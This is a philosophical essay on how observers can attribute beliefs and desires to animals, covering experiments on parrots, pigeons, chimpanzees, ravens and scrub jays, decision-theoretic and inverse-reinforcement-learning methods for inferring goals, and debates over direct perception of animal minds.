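Alex clearly meets Allen's first condition, and his success with unfamiliar combinations shows that he hadn't memorised the pairs. The scores don't show whether he meets the other two conditions. When Alex gave a wrong answer, his trainers usually told him "no" and let him try again, so they detected the mistake. He improved with training, but Allen requires an animal to improve because it can detect mistakes itself. Davidson would say that correction had merely changed Alex's habits. Alex would have provided better evidence if he had sometimes changed a wrong answer before anyone reacted. He is also an awkward example of a wordless thinker, because he answered in English.

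Andrews and Radenovic think such findings refute Stich's claim that nothing we could discover would let us say what an animal believes. The findings about Alex come close to refuting it, because he distinguished sameness of colour from sameness of shape, as we do, so "he thinks they are the same colour" is a fair description. But Stich had already granted, for the sake of argument, that Fido has *a* concept that covers most bones, and argued that we have no word for that concept.

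Allen's conditions help with this because they direct attention to what the animal itself treats as a mistake. Suppose Fido bites the plastic bone, drops it, and sniffs more carefully next time. That suggests the plastic bone didn't belong to the category he was using. If he chews it happily all afternoon and is just as keen on the next one, his category probably includes plastic bones, and "something good to chew" would describe what he was looking for better than "a bone". A list of everything that attracts Fido can't distinguish these cases, because the plastic bone attracts him at first in both.

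### Pigeons and numbers

Beck (2013), in *Why we can't say what animals think*, agrees that animals have thoughts and that nobody can say precisely what those thoughts are. He thinks the most likely explanation is that the thoughts have a different *format* from sentences. The other explanations he considers are that researchers have had too little time (Armstrong's answer), that animals can't talk, and that they think things unfamiliar to us. Writing for general readers, Beck (2019) compared stating an animal's thought to putting the *Mona Lisa* into words, where one can get close but not all the way. He means only that animals don't think in sentences like ours, not that they think in pictures. Even Sarah, a chimpanzee who learned a rudimentary language, never acquired the grammar of a three-year-old.

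Experiments on number show what a different format might involve. In the 1950s, the psychologist Francis Mechner trained rats to press one lever a set number of times before going to another. They tended to press about the right number of times, but their totals varied more as the required number grew. Many animals judge amounts approximately like this, and how well they can tell two amounts apart depends on the ratio between them. If a pigeon can just tell 8 pecks from 10 (a ratio of 0.8), it should also be able to tell 40 from 50 (also 0.8), but not 48 from 50 (0.96).

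This pigeon's thought is hard to put into English. "There were fifty pecks" is too exact, because the pigeon can't tell fifty from forty-eight. "There were about fifty" is better, but we understand "about fifty" through the exact number fifty, which the pigeon doesn't have. Psychologists explain the ratios by supposing that the brain uses an analogue quantity, which grows with the number of pecks, as the mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature, and becomes less precise as it grows.

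Beck argued in an earlier paper that such states don't involve concepts. *Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content* describes the test he relied on, the philosopher Gareth Evans's "Generality Constraint". Roughly, anyone who has the concepts for two thoughts should be able to recombine them into others. The imaginary pigeon can compare 40 with 50 and 48 with 60, but not 48 with 50, so it seems to fail the test. The paper replies that pigeons probably have no concepts of numbers but could have "numerical-ish" ones, which represent amounts diffusely and might pass. A defender could say that the pigeon has no concept of 48 or of 50, so it isn't failing to combine them.

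Someone who rejects representationalism can accept all these results. How well the pigeon can tell two amounts apart depends on their ratio, and its thoughts about amounts are only as exact as this ability. English number words fit these thoughts badly because we learn the words by counting, where 48 and 49 are as different as 1 and 2. Glock had the same kind of mismatch in mind when he called our reports of animals' thoughts incongruous. He can also say that the analogue quantity in the pigeon's brain is the vehicle of its ability.

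Beck (2023) also argues, in *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, that when we perceive magnitudes, what we perceive is often analogue partly because the vehicle is. The pigeon's choices don't establish this claim about what makes a content the content it is, because they would be the same if the vehicle merely enabled the pigeon to tell amounts apart. The pigeon's thoughts are hard to state because the distinctions it makes don't match those our words express. An analogue format alone doesn't make a content hard to state. A mercury thermometer is analogue, and we can still say that it reads between 19 and 20 degrees. But the format of the pigeon's brain states may well explain why the two sets of distinctions don't match, and to that extent Beck and Glock can both be right.

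### The cow and the smell of the cow

Even when we have found the right category, an animal may be responding to cues that indicate the thing we mention rather than to the thing itself. Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, points out that people recognise cows by their look, their mooing and the smell of manure. A horse in a cow costume, with a hidden loudspeaker and some manure, could fool almost anybody. Our thoughts of cows are therefore more reliably connected with these cues than with cows, yet they are about cows. Any theory that explains content by reliable connections has to account for this.

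Buckner thinks this problem lies behind a long argument about chimpanzees. Low-ranking chimpanzees prefer food that a dominant chimpanzee can't see. They may understand what it sees, or they may just avoid food in a straight line from its eyes. They have to use the direction of its gaze in either case, so sceptics such as Daniel Povinelli argued that such experiments can't tell the two explanations apart.

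The philosopher Robert Lurz, another sceptic, designed an experiment to avoid this problem. A low-ranking chimpanzee first learns that the dominant one takes yellow bananas and ignores orange fakes, and separately that a red screen makes yellow objects look orange. It then finds a yellow banana on its own side of the screen. If it goes for the banana, Lurz would conclude that it knows how the banana *looks* to the other animal. Buckner replies that the chimpanzee might only have learned to treat "yellow thing behind a red screen" and "orange thing in the open" as the same kind of situation, because both seem to offer the same opportunities for action. The chimpanzee would then expect the dominant animal to ignore the banana, without any idea of how things look to others.

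Buckner concludes that ingenious experiments won't end the argument until researchers agree on what it takes to represent seeing rather than gaze. He adapts a proposal that Dretske made in 1986 and looks at how an animal's use of cues changes as it learns. On his account, an animal represents a distant fact if it can notice when its present cues mislead it and revise them, and if these revisions bring it closer to tracking that fact. The animal need not track the fact perfectly or be able to learn every possible cue. This test is close to Allen's, which Buckner cites.

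On this proposal, researchers should try to teach chimpanzees that a blind rival's gaze doesn't matter, or that sounds and lighting also affect what a rival can notice. Buckner also suggests an enclosure where a chimpanzee sees the screens from one place and the food from another, and has to combine the two views to work out which food is safe. If chimpanzees learned all this, the hypothesis that they keep track of what a rival sees would explain why they picked up some cues and dropped others. No single cue would explain it. He adds that chimpanzees don't need to keep track of gaze for its own sake, because they want to avoid the beating that follows when the dominant animal *sees* them.

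Buckner acknowledges that this reasoning has a limit. Chimpanzees seem to choose stones for cracking nuts by weight, but Povinelli suggests that they respond only to the effort of lifting them. Unlike gaze, which matters to a chimpanzee only as a sign of something else, effort is unpleasant in itself. The chimpanzee therefore has a reason to keep track of effort whether or not it thinks about weight, so appealing to its needs doesn't favour either description.

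Buckner writes in terms of representation, but all his evidence would come from what animals learn to do. He also says researchers could drop the word "represent" if they described the rival explanations precisely. Glock could follow that suggestion and speak of an ability to keep track of what others see.

### How far experiments can narrow a content

The most informative experiments vary the cues while keeping the fact the same, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) describes several, including one in which Povinelli and Timothy Eddy let chimpanzees beg for food from one of two people. The chimpanzees avoided people whose backs were turned but begged from people with buckets over their heads, who couldn't see them either. This suggested that they were responding to which way a person's body faced, not to what the person saw. Critics replied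 that chimpanzees more often compete for food than cooperate over it, and that they might not know that people can't see through buckets.

In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed letting chimpanzees try on two pairs of goggles, one transparent and one opaque. From a distance the pairs would differ only in the colour of their frames, so a chimpanzee would have to draw on its own experience to judge what someone else wearing them could see. Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner later applied the same logic to ravens, giving them experience of looking through a peephole into the next room. When the ravens later hid food with the peephole open and heard another raven behind the wall, they guarded the food as if that raven could see them. The sounds came from a loudspeaker, so the ravens had no gaze to follow. Some sceptics are still not satisfied. Andrews had argued early on that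 a chimpanzee might pass the goggles test by learning what others can *do* in each pair, without thinking about what they see.

We can narrow down simpler contents in the same way. Rhesus monkeys that had seen two aubergines go behind a screen looked longer when only one was there afterwards, as Wynn's infants did with toys. "It expects two things" explains this, but "it expects something purple" doesn't.

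The same methods apply to the dog in the garden. If it barks just as hard when a cat climbs a telegraph pole, then "up a tree" is too specific a description of its thought. The dog distinguishes oaks from maples if it learns that cats can jump from the maples to a wall but have to climb back down the oaks, and so waits under the oaks but runs to the wall when a cat climbs a maple. It can do this even if it knows nothing about acorns. If nothing it does depends on how old things are, there is no reason to say that it thinks of the oak as the oldest thing in the garden. The third step of the argument from opacity is therefore too strong, because it treats three descriptions alike although an observer could confirm or exclude each one.

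No behavioural test will distinguish some pairs of descriptions. If every oak the dog can ever meet has a certain smell, and nothing else does, the dog may never do anything that shows whether it is thinking of "an oak" or "a tree that smells like that". Fodor would look for the answer in the dog's brain, but he would then face Egan's difficulty, that a circuit may not determine whether it stands for a cat or for something furry. Glock would say there is nothing left to find. We can test a person further by describing an oak that has lost its smell and asking her whether it is still an oak.

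## Working out beliefs and desires from choices

Once we have the right words for what a dog might believe, we still have to find out whether it acts on that belief. A dog that runs to its bowl when a bell rings may think that dinner is ready, or it may run out of habit. Both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as nothing changes. So psychologists change something that would affect the behaviour of an animal acting on a belief but not one acting out of habit.

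### Habits and beliefs

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whatever they did. They then put some rats off the food they had worked for, and others off the free food, by making them ill after they ate it. When the rats could press the lever again, it no longer delivered food. The rats put off the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

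If the rats had pressed only out of habit, they should have kept pressing after this treatment, because pressing had never made them ill. They also couldn't learn during the test that pressing brought something nasty, because it brought nothing. General queasiness doesn't explain the result either, because both groups had been ill. The rats seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad.

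Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less once they disliked the pellets, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as before. Later studies haven't always found this effect of longer training. But if Adams was right, one rat may press because it wants a pellet and thinks pressing will bring one, while another presses out of habit, and nobody could tell them apart by watching a single press.

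Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson's 1998 experiment on scrub jays led to the work with buried crickets that Danón uses against Hutto. Each jay hid peanuts in one half of a sand-filled tray and wax worms, which jays prefer, in the other half. It hid the two foods 120 hours apart and could search the whole tray 4 hours after hiding the second, so the worms had been in the sand for either 4 or 124 hours. One group of jays had already learned that worms rot. For the test, the experimenters removed all the food and put in fresh sand, so the birds couldn't see or smell what had been there.

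Four of the five birds in this group searched the worm side first after 4 hours, and all five searched the peanut side first after 124 hours. A second group had always found fresh worms, because the experimenters secretly replaced the old ones, and all of these birds went to the worm side first after both delays. This suggests that the first group had not simply forgotten where the worms were or lost their taste for them. In a third group, whose worms had always disappeared by the end of the long delay, 29 per cent of the birds tried the peanuts first after 124 hours.

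An association between a place and a food isn't enough to explain the jays' choices, because they chose differently after different delays. According to *Why might animals remember?*, they even change their expectations about a kind of food when they find that other food of that kind has rotted at an unexpected rate. *Episodic memory in animals?* points out that a rat can learn to press a left lever for water and a right lever for food without remembering any particular event. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* reports that chimpanzees failed a test similar to the jays' but still found rewards by associating them with locations.

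Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, repeated the experiment with four trays, two of which the birds had never been able to hide food in. With only two trays, a bird that has forgotten where the worms are will search the nuts quite often by chance. After four hours, all four birds that completed the experiment went to the worm tray first. After 76 hours, one went to the nuts, one to the worms and two to the unused trays, as expected if they were guessing. Over the whole test, the birds searched the nut tray most after the long delay, but this pattern wasn't statistically significant.

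Worsfold and colleagues think their results support the earlier findings. The results do support them for the short delay, but four birds are too few to show much about the long delay. The original experiment is still better evidence that jays can learn to avoid old worms, because its second group showed that the birds could still remember where old worms were and still wanted them.

### Criteria for belief

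Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, try to give a general account of what such experiments should look for. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest because they smell oleic acid, so knowing that an ant has detected the smell is enough to predict what it will do. A belief isn't tied to one action in this way. Someone who believes the sun is shining may go to the beach if they want a tan, or stay at home if they are worried about skin cancer.

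Learning alone is not enough to justify attributing beliefs and desires to an animal. When a predator approaches its nest on foot, the piping plover, a bird, pretends to have a broken wing and lures the predator away. Plovers can learn that a particular person is harmless. But once a plover takes someone for a predator in this situation, it always responds with the same display, so what it has learned affects only when it performs a fixed routine.

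Starzak and Newen propose three criteria for belief:

- The animal behaves flexibly, and can use what it learns for new kinds of action as well as to trigger old routines.
- Its behaviour depends on inner states that carry information, and these can combine with one another and with different desires.
- It responds to new information, sorts it into categories and corrects its earlier information when the evidence changes.

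Rats in a maze with eight arms can learn that if there is ordinary food in the second arm in the morning, there will be chocolate in the seventh at midday. They can also learn a new rule when the experimenters change the arrangement. Starzak and Newen conclude that these rats have simple beliefs made up of information about a kind of food, a place and a time. Starzak and Newen also think states can be more or less like beliefs. On their view, a vervet monkey's information about who is related to whom is more like a belief than its information about eagles, because it affects much more of what the monkey does. A jay's memory of its worms might guide only its searches for food, and would then be less like a full belief.

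The second criterion makes this account representationalist, because it defines beliefs partly by the kind of inner states that produce behaviour. But the evidence comes almost entirely from behaviour. Starzak and Newen measure how belief-like an animal's states are by how flexibly it uses information, and they think we can do this before we know exactly what it believes. Glock, who helped start the paper, could keep the first and third criteria and treat the inner states as the vehicle of the animal's abilities. The experiments on rats and jays would support his version equally well.

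### The scream that was meant to kill an eagle

Behaviour shows what an animal wants only given what it thinks, and what it thinks only given what it wants, so an observer who is free to choose both can explain any action. An animal that screams when it sees an eagle may want to warn its companions, but Jonathan Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, points out that the scream also fits the theory that it wants to eat the eagle and thinks the noise will kill the bird. *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (Bennett 1990) gives two explanations for an animal climbing a tree: it wants to be warm and thinks there is a fire up there, or it is hungry and thinks the treetop is edible.

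Stalnaker's definitions allow all these pairs. Bennett proposes narrowing the choice by constraining both beliefs and desires. We should connect an animal's beliefs with its surroundings and what its senses can detect, and assume that its basic desires change slowly unless something observable changes them, as when a hungry animal has just eaten. We then look for one account of its beliefs and desires that fits many actions. If the screaming animal never tries to eat a dead eagle, or also screams when it sees a snake, that counts as evidence against the absurd theory.

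The second assumption needs care. Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then tested them when they were no longer hungry. They pressed less only if they had already had a chance to eat that food when they weren't hungry. So an observer who knows that a rat has just eaten can't assume that it wants the food less and will therefore work less for it. Bennett can include the rat's past experience among the things that change its desires, but then the observer has to know about that experience.

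Bennett also suggests a way to choose the content of a belief. If an animal calls whenever a dark patch appears in a clear sky, we can explain this as a simple response to a sight. But suppose it calls in dozens of situations that share no particular sight, sound or smell, only that each gives it evidence of a predator nearby. We then need the idea of a nearby predator to describe when it calls, and Bennett thinks this entitles us to say that the animal believes there is one. The animal can still be mistaken, because Bennett requires only that the situation seem to the animal, from what it perceives, like one in which its action would succeed. Malcolm's dog, for example, barks at an empty oak in just the circumstances in which, on other days, there would be a cat in it.

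Many researchers also follow an "economy rule" of never crediting an animal with more thought than they need to explain its behaviour. Suppose a chimpanzee called Sherman signs for a rake, and another called Austin brings it. Sherman may have wanted Austin to *think* that he wanted the rake, but it is simpler to suppose he just wanted Austin to bring it. In 1990 Bennett thought that, without such a rule, research on animal minds would be too undisciplined to be worth doing.

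A year later Bennett thought the rule was only useful advice. If two explanations predict different behaviour, researchers should look for that behaviour rather than use the rule to choose between them. The rule works well on Earth because most animal thinking here happens to be simple, but on another planet it might usually give the wrong answer. When two explanations predict the same behaviour, he prefers the one without unnecessary complications, as scientists do with any theory. For example, we might say that an animal lacks the concept of four, or that it has the concept but something almost always stops the animal from using it. The second explanation adds an obstacle, and we should accept it only if we have some other reason to think the obstacle exists.

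Bennett sets a high standard for saying that an animal wants to change another animal's beliefs. If it calls and its companions climb trees, it may just want them to climb trees. Even if some climb, some run and some freeze, it may just want them not to get eaten. He therefore imagines an object called a Quark, which the animals can eat, shelter under or use to crack coconuts. If an animal calls when a Quark is near, and its companions respond in all these ways depending on what they need, no single result explains why it calls. The simplest explanation is that it wants them to know about the Quark. Bennett did not know whether any real animal behaves like this.

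### Two boxes

A simple example shows how far experiments can separate beliefs from desires. An ape sees a raisin in the left box and a peanut in the right box. It can try to open only one, and the lids sometimes stick. We'll suppose the ape multiplies its confidence that each box will open by how much it likes the food inside, and picks the box with the larger result.

An ape picks the left box, which holds a raisin, over the right box, which holds a peanut. According to hypothesis A, it likes both foods equally but thinks the left box is more likely to open. According to hypothesis B, it thinks the boxes are equally likely to open but likes raisins twice as much as peanuts. Both hypotheses predict this choice. The experimenter then swaps the foods while the ape watches. Hypothesis A still predicts left, because the ape still thinks that box is more likely to open, while hypothesis B predicts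 right, where the raisin is now.

| Hypothesis | Confidence (left, right) | Liking (raisin, peanut) | Raisin on left | Raisin on right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.4 | 1, 1 | 0.9 against 0.4: left | 0.9 against 0.4: left |
| B | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 1 | 1.0 against 0.5: left | 0.5 against 1.0: right |
| C | 0.9, 0.4 | 3, 1 | 2.7 against 0.4: left | 0.9 against 1.2: right |

Suppose the ape now goes right. This rules out A, but not the beliefs the ape has in A. In hypothesis C, the ape has the same confidence in each box as in A, but it likes raisins enough to risk the stiffer lid for one, so C fits both trials. Any hypothesis fits both trials if the ape likes raisins more than peanuts by a larger factor than it trusts one box more than the other. In C, it likes raisins 3 times as much and trusts the left box 2.25 times as much.

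We can separate B from C by putting a raisin in each box. B predicts that the ape won't care which it gets, since each is worth 1.0. C predicts that it will go left, because the left raisin is worth 2.7 and the right one 1.2. The food is the same on both sides, so only the ape's confidence can affect its choice. Clayton and Dickinson used their second group of jays in a similar way, to show that birds still wanted worms after a long delay.

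No further trial with these boxes will rule out hypothesis D, which says that the ape trusts the boxes equally, as in B, but *dislikes* raisins twice as much as peanuts and always picks the worse option. When the raisin is on the left, the left box scores −1.0 and the right −0.5, so the ape goes left, to the worse box. D turns B's likes into dislikes and also reverses how the ape chooses, so D and B predict the same choice in every possible trial. The choices therefore don't count against D, though nobody would take it seriously.

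### When choices fix beliefs and desires

The British philosopher Frank Ramsey showed in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, how to measure a person's confidence and desires together. To adapt his method to an ape, we can imagine a machine that opens one of two doors and lets the ape have the food behind it. In one arrangement a raisin is behind the left door and a peanut is behind the right, and in the other they are swapped. If the ape prefers raisins but doesn't care which arrangement it gets, it must think that each door is equally likely to open. We can conclude this without knowing *how much* it prefers raisins.

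We can now use the machine to build a scale for the ape's desires. A peanut counts as 0 and a raisin as 1. If the ape is just as happy with a piece of apple as with an even chance of a peanut or a raisin, the apple counts as 0.5. If it is just as happy with a grape as with an even chance of the apple or a raisin, the grape counts as 0.75. We can then use the scale to measure the ape's confidence in something else, such as whether a second machine will open its left door. Suppose the ape is just as happy with a grape as with a gamble that yields a raisin if the left door opens and a peanut if it doesn't. The gamble must be worth 0.75 to the ape, so its confidence that the left door will open is 0.75.

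This method assumes that the ape always aims for the highest average value, contrary to hypothesis D, and that it cares which door opens only because of the food it gets. The ape's choices must also be consistent. If it preferred apples to grapes only every other day, its choices would not give a reliable scale.

The American statistician Leonard Savage turned this idea into a more general theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Suppose someone can rank every possible action, and the rankings obey certain rules. One rule is that if two actions would have the same result if it rained, the person's preference between them must not depend on what that result is. Savage proved that such a person chooses *as if* they were combining a set of probabilities with a scale of values. The choices fix the probabilities completely, and they fix the values except for the scale's zero and unit.

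People often break Savage's rules in experiments, and no animal could rank every possible action. Savage's theorem also assumes that a result is worth the same whatever else happens. If an ape enjoys a raisin twice as much when it comes from the left box, a confidence of 0.45 in that box will produce the same choices as a confidence of 0.9 without the extra enjoyment. Even when a creature chooses as if it had certain probabilities, the theorem does not establish whether anything inside the creature represents them. A dispositionalist can therefore use Savage's numbers as an exact summary of what the creature tends to choose.

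Decision theorists call these probabilities "beliefs", and people may object to that word when the chooser isn't a person. In Jessica's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a comic post on a statistics blog, a speaker wants to infer a language model's values from its decisions and its reported beliefs. The audience objects to the word "beliefs", and then to every replacement the speaker offers.

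### Why simplicity doesn't help

In computer science, working out a creature's goals from its behaviour is called "inverse reinforcement learning". Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a number for how good each outcome is, and looks for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) studied the reverse problem and noticed that some rewards fit any behaviour. If every outcome is worth zero, for example, no choice is better than any other, so the reward fits whatever the creature does. They therefore looked for a reward that makes the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives, and among such rewards they preferred simpler ones. These preferences are sensible, but the researchers chose them without deriving them from the behaviour.

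Ng and Russell assumed that the creature chooses well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) considered creatures that may be irrational, as people and animals sometimes are. An observer then has to work out both what a creature wants and how it turns its wants into actions, including any mistakes it makes in doing so. Armstrong and Mindermann found that, whatever we suppose a creature wants, some way of turning wants into actions would produce exactly its behaviour.

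One might hope to escape this by choosing the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity won't pick out the right one. They measure how simple an explanation is by the length of the shortest computer program that states it. Suppose we know everything the ape would do in every situation. Here are three very short explanations of it all:

- The ape is perfectly rational, and what it wants in each situation is to do exactly what it does.
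- The ape always does what it wants least, and what it wants least is exactly what it does.
- The ape wants nothing, and simply follows the rule that describes its behaviour.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of the ape's behaviour and a few extra words, so hardly any explanation that covers all of its behaviour can be shorter. A sensible explanation might say that the ape wants raisins but often grabs the nearest box when it is impatient. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this explanation will probably be longer because it has to separate the ape's desires from its lapses. We know it is better only because we already have some idea of what counts as a mistake.

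This result affects Bennett's preference for simple explanations more than his other advice. A good summary of the ape's behaviour will mention raisins, since the ape keeps finding ways to get them. All three short explanations contain that summary, but they differ on whether the pattern counts as wanting raisins, hating raisins or neither. Interpretivists would use the principle of charity to settle this. Biology gives some support for applying it to animals, since a species that wanted what it needed but reliably chose what it least wanted would soon starve. But charity is still a further premise that more observations of the ape's choices couldn't establish.

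### Recovering a model of the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from a creature's known goals and its behaviour, and work out how the world responds to what it does. Planning instead starts from the goals and how the world responds, and works out what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and how the world responds, and works out the goals.

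Their theorem concerns an agent that can take on many different goals, each consisting of several steps. The agent can be imperfect, as long as its chance of success stays above a fixed fraction of the best possible chance for every goal up to a certain length. From what the agent does when given various goals, one can work out approximately how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. They call these approximate probabilities a "world model".

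As a rough example, suppose a robot can pull a handle that sometimes opens a door. We tell it to either press a red button and then have the door open at most 60 times in 100 pulls, or press a green button and then have it open more than 60 times. A competent robot presses the button for whichever result is more likely. We then repeat the test with other numbers in place of 60. If the robot presses green for numbers well below 70 and red for numbers well above 70, we can infer from its choices that the door opens on about 70 per cent of pulls, even though the robot never tells us so.

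Richens and colleagues prove a limit on how far such an estimate can be from the truth. Let *P* be the real probability, *n* the greatest number of steps in the goals, and δ (delta) the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. Then

error ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If *P* is 0.5 and the agent is perfect at goals of up to 51 steps, the estimate is wrong by at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. With goals of up to 5,001 steps, the largest possible error falls to 0.01. If the agent has only half the best possible chance of success at 51 steps, the largest possible error is about 0.14. So even an agent that often fails must behave in a way that reflects the world accurately, provided it can manage long enough goals.

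They also tried a simplified version of the method on agents in an artificial world with 20 situations and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents. The method still recovered the probabilities fairly accurately, and the average error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

The result doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could work out the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the choices were perfect. The theorem also assumes that the world works the same way from one day to the next, and that the agent can see everything relevant about its situation, which isn't true of a dog chasing a cat that has gone out of sight.

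The theorem doesn't solve Bennett's problem either. Researchers can type a goal into a robot, but they can't give a dog a goal that way, so they have to work out what the dog wants from the same behaviour that is supposed to show what it thinks. The recovered model also describes how the world really works rather than how the agent thinks it works. Richens and colleagues show that the method can recover the agent's own view if we assume that it acts almost as well as possible given how it thinks the world works, but they acknowledge that this assumes from the start that the agent has a world model.

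### Whether the model is inside the agent

*General agents contain world models* shows that a capable agent's behaviour has to contain as much information about the world as an accurate model would. The title seems to support representationalism, and Richens and colleagues present their result as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no inner model because the world is its own best model. The result does limit what Brooks can claim, since no agent could be so capable in a world it had learned nothing about.

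But their method uses only the agent's behaviour, unlike the probes that read a board position from inside Othello-GPT. Suppose a machine of Block's kind stored a separate instruction for every goal and every possible history. If the instructions were good enough, the method would recover the same model from it as from an agent that planned each step, though no single part of the machine would stand for how likely the door was to open. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show that an agent *uses* a model, for instance to plan, or settle any deeper question about what the agent knows.

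In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed to prove that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the proof shows only that a good controller always does the same thing in the same situation. By that standard, even a device that did the same thing in every situation would count as a model. Their own theorem avoids this objection because one can use the recovered model to predict what will happen in the world.

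The model recovered from an agent's choices is primarily a description of what the agent can do. If a dog could reach the cat by many different routes, and changed its route sensibly whenever someone shut a gate, we could draw a plan of the garden from its choices. Glock could accept the plan as a summary of the dog's abilities. A representationalist needs a further premise to conclude that the dog's brain contains something like the plan. The best candidate is that a separate instruction for every goal and every route would take up too much room, so the dog must store its information more compactly. That is plausible, but compact storage may or may not have parts that stand for gates and trees, and researchers would have to examine the brain to find out.

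Bennett imagined discovering that an animal's behaviour, which fits a certain belief perfectly, comes from thousands of separate mechanisms, each linking one kind of input to one kind of response, with no single item responsible for the pattern. He was undecided about whether we would still say that the animal had the belief. He was sometimes strongly inclined to answer "Why not?", but elsewhere in the same paper he wrote as if a belief were something inside the animal that helps it manage a complicated world.

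## What posture and facial expression tell an observer

Working out an ape's beliefs from its choices takes many trials, but people who watch a dog run with its head up, plant its front paws on an oak and bark into the branches will say at once what it thinks. They don't seem to compare hypotheses. Some philosophers think observers see the dog's excitement in its bearing, while others think observers infer it from signs. Psychologists have tested how often such judgements are right, but their results don't settle the philosophical dispute by themselves, because people can see things wrongly and infer things correctly.

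### Seeing and inferring

*On Direct Social Perception* gives everyday examples of what perceiving a state of mind would be. A dog suddenly barks, and a runner sees that her partner is afraid of it. A friend reaches towards a cake, and we see that he wants a piece. Proponents of direct perception hold that the runner literally sees the fear, without first seeing her partner flinch and then concluding that he must be afraid.

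Dale Jamieson (1998), in *Science, Knowledge, and Animal Minds*, defends our ordinary practice of attributing mental states to animals. He sides with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought it as evident as any truth that animals think and reason. In Jamieson's opinion, recent philosophers and scientists have doubted this because of their ideas about philosophy and science rather than anything they have learned about animals. Morris (2017), in *Direct perception of animal mind*, also thinks that our everyday sense of animals as thinking and feeling is well founded.

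In *Can We Understand Animal Minds?* (1994), Michael Bavidge and Ian Ground define expression as the way a creature's point of view shows itself in the world. They imagine aliens who fly past the earth while we wave at them frantically. The aliens record every movement of our arms but don't recognise that anybody is waving, so they miss an objective fact about us. Bavidge and Ground think a scientist who records only an animal's movements can miss the same kind of fact.

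On this view, an expression also gets its significance from the rest of what the animal does. A laugh can be helpless or merely polite, and what it conveys depends partly on how else the person might have laughed. If a dog had only one bark, which never varied and always accompanied the same brain state, a scientist could match the bark to that state perfectly and still not know what the dog was expressing. A real dog growls one way over a bone and another way in a tug-of-war, and we understand each growl by how it differs from the other.

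The American philosopher Alice Crary argues in *Inside Ethics* (2016) that an observer needs a sense of what matters in an animal's life to recognise what the animal is expressing. In her view, someone who tries to look at the animal neutrally will miss things that are there. But the same sense could also make an observer see things that aren't there, as seems to happen to some dog owners.

People who think we infer states of mind reply that we see only behaviour. A doctor can glance at an X-ray and say at once that a bone is broken, but only because she has learned what breaks look like. The runner's judgement may be just as fast and just as indirect. But the brain does a lot of unnoticed work even when we see a cup on a table. If that work were enough to make a judgement an inference, we wouldn't see cups either. So defenders of direct perception should claim only that the runner doesn't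 *rely on* a separate belief about flinching as her reason.

One could also hold that we can't see fear itself, but that the look of a cowering dog justifies us in calling it afraid, without any argument. On this view, people watching the dog through a window would have nearly everything they need to attribute fear to it.

Intentions are harder to see than fear. Hardly anyone will deny that we can see a cat's intention to catch a bird, if this only means seeing that its movements are aimed at the bird. The claim that we can see a plan the cat made before it moved is much less plausible.

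Mistakes don't refute the view that we can directly see that an animal is hurt. The piping plover's broken-wing display looks just like a real injury and fools people as well as predators, but a coat on a hook can also look like a man in the dark, and we don't conclude that nobody ever sees a man. John McDowell argued along these lines in *Criteria, Defeasibility, and Knowledge* (1982). When a person pretends to be in pain, we see only what looks like pain, but when the pain is real, we can see that the person is in pain. The observer may not be able to tell which of these is happening, however, and so still needs some way of checking.

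Shaun Gallagher and Daniel Hutto think that even adults understand one another mostly by responding to faces, voices, gestures and postures, without attributing beliefs or desires. Infants begin to do this very early, and after their first year they also follow people's gaze and point at things. In *Embodied Social Cognition*, Spaulding (2011) reconstructs the argument for this view as having three premises, all of which she rejects: only something with the structure of a sentence could carry content, only public languages supply such sentences, and attitudes without content best explain what infants and animals do.

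Part of Hutto's evidence for the second premise is that deaf children whose families don't sign do badly on false-belief tests until they learn a sign language. This suggests that language helps children think *about* beliefs, but it doesn't show that they had no beliefs before they learned to sign. It would be odd to say that a deaf child looking under the bed for her shoes didn't believe they were there.

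Even if Spaulding is right, we may still be able to see that a dog is frightened. We would just have no reason to stop there, and could also say what the dog thinks is about to happen.

### Clever Hans and the guilty look

In 1904, crowds in Berlin watched a horse called Clever Hans answer questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, a retired teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught the horse arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans with numbers on cards and reported that the horse tapped correctly 98 per cent of the time when the questioner had seen the card and 8 per cent when the questioner hadn't.

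Pfungst found that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, then raised their heads a tiny amount when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw this movement. To test the explanation, Pfungst took the horse's place. He asked 25 people to think of a number, tapped with his hand while watching their heads, and found that all but two made the same movement.

Clever Hans was very good at reading posture, though the crowds were wrong to think he could do sums, and people usually tell his story as a warning against crediting animals with thoughts. He didn't need to know that anyone was thinking of a number, because he only had to stop tapping when the questioner's head rose. Even Pfungst, who did know this when he took the horse's place, couldn't have got the number seven from the head movement alone and had to count his own taps.

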